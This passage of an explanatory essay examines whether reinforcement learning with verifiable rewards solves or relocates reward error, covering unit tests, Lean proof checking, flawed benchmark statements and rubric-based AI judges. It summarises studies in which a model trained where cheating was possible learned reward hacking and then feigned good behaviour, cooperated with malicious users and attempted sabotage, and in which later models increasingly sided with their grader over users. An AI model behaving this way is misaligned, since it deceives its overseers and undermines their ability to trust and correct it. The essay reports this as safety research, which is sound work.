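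The tasks come from a single organisation, and hand-grading has its own errors. The 17-point gap can't be attributed to verifiable rewards, since the two companies' methods differ in many ways. But a developer who relied on checkable tasks would have missed a large difference between two models on work for which nobody has written a verifier.

### Whether the habit of cheating spreads

A policy that learns to satisfy a flawed verifier might carry some of that behaviour into tasks that have no verifier. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to feign good behaviour, cooperate with malicious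 users and attempt sabotage, although the training had rewarded none of these.

Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations then hid part of the problem, because the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three methods worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. With the last method, the model still cheated but no longer misbehaved in other ways. So the harm seems to come more from a model learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules than from the undeserved reward. The wrong programs in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* read as honest attempts, so rewarding them may not teach a model to cheat, though the study did not test this.

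The Anthropic researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so their experiment shows what can happen but not how often. However, a little of this knowledge may be enough for models to start cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that first trained six models on a set of examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of training on rewards.

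Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), tested whose wishes a model follows. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more. If that tendency carries over to work that people judge, verifiable rewards could make human oversight harder, because the model would be seeking the reviewer's approval even in fields where no program had ever scored it. This possibility still needs testing, because the beliefs were artificial and the models lacked the training that normally follows.

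### Formal proof as the limiting case

Verifiable rewards come closest to removing the problem in formal mathematics. When a proof is written in Lean, a language for mathematics, a computer checks every step and accepts the theorem only if each one follows. Unit tests, by contrast, try a program on only some inputs.

Suppose an AI system writes a proof of a famous conjecture that runs to 10 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need nearly four months to finish. Nobody would have to read it, because the computer checks every line.

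People would still have to check that the theorem proved was the conjecture they had in mind, by reading the formal statement and the definitions behind it and confirming that the proof adds no assumptions. The statement, definitions and any added assumptions are short compared with the proof, and many mathematicians can examine them independently. The rest of the proof cannot mislead them about whether the theorem is true, however clever or obscure it is.

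A formal statement is easy to check if the problem is well known and its definitions are standard, but other statements can be flawed. A theorem that begins "for every whole number that is both even and odd" is trivially true whatever follows, because no such numbers exist. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements like this one and others that nobody could prove. Errors also arise when a model translates ordinary answers into formal statements. In one system that does this, about 15% of the answers that passed were wrong.

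### Where the error ends up

Most of what people ask of AI has no verifier of this kind. No program can decide whether an essay is insightful or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. Developers often use rubrics for such tasks, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks the answer against one by one.

This can go wrong in two places, the judge's verdicts and the criteria themselves. In a study of medical answers that Gupta and Joshi cover, a weak judge increasingly credited the policy with meeting criteria it had not met. These mistakes made up 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78% of prompts. The criteria had left out something that mattered, so better verdicts did not help.

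The test for telling a solution from a relocation therefore gives a different result for each kind of verifier:

| Verifier | Error that remains | With further training | How people can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The statement does not mean what people intended | Stays put if people write the statement | Read the statement and definitions |
| Answer checker | Mostly correct answers that it rejects | Usually slows learning | Inspect a sample of rejected answers |
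| Unit tests | Faults on untested inputs, and poor quality | Stayed level in small models over 800 steps | Run more tests and review accepted code |
| Rubric with an AI judge | Wrong verdicts and missing criteria | Grew with a weak judge | Compare with judgements made without the rubric |

When people state the theorem themselves, the error in the reward shrinks to almost nothing and stays there, which solves the problem. If the policy also writes the statement, it can produce one that is easy to prove but means little, so a reader must again judge whether the work is any good.

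Unit tests move the error to a better place, a file that engineers can read and repair. A check that takes little compute can also find many of the gaps in the tests before training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and used them to predict fairly well which problems would later reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of the false positives. Code quality is a harder problem, because no test covers whatever makes a maintainer send a change back.

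A rubric moves the error least, because the judge's blind spots remain. Unlike a rater looking at a finished answer, whoever writes the rubric also has to foresee everything that matters.

Success with verifiable rewards could also make the remaining work harder to oversee. Because a program checks the answers in mathematics and code, training on them can continue long after people can no longer follow the results. When the same model then writes a research plan or a safety assessment, the reader has to judge it without a program to check it.
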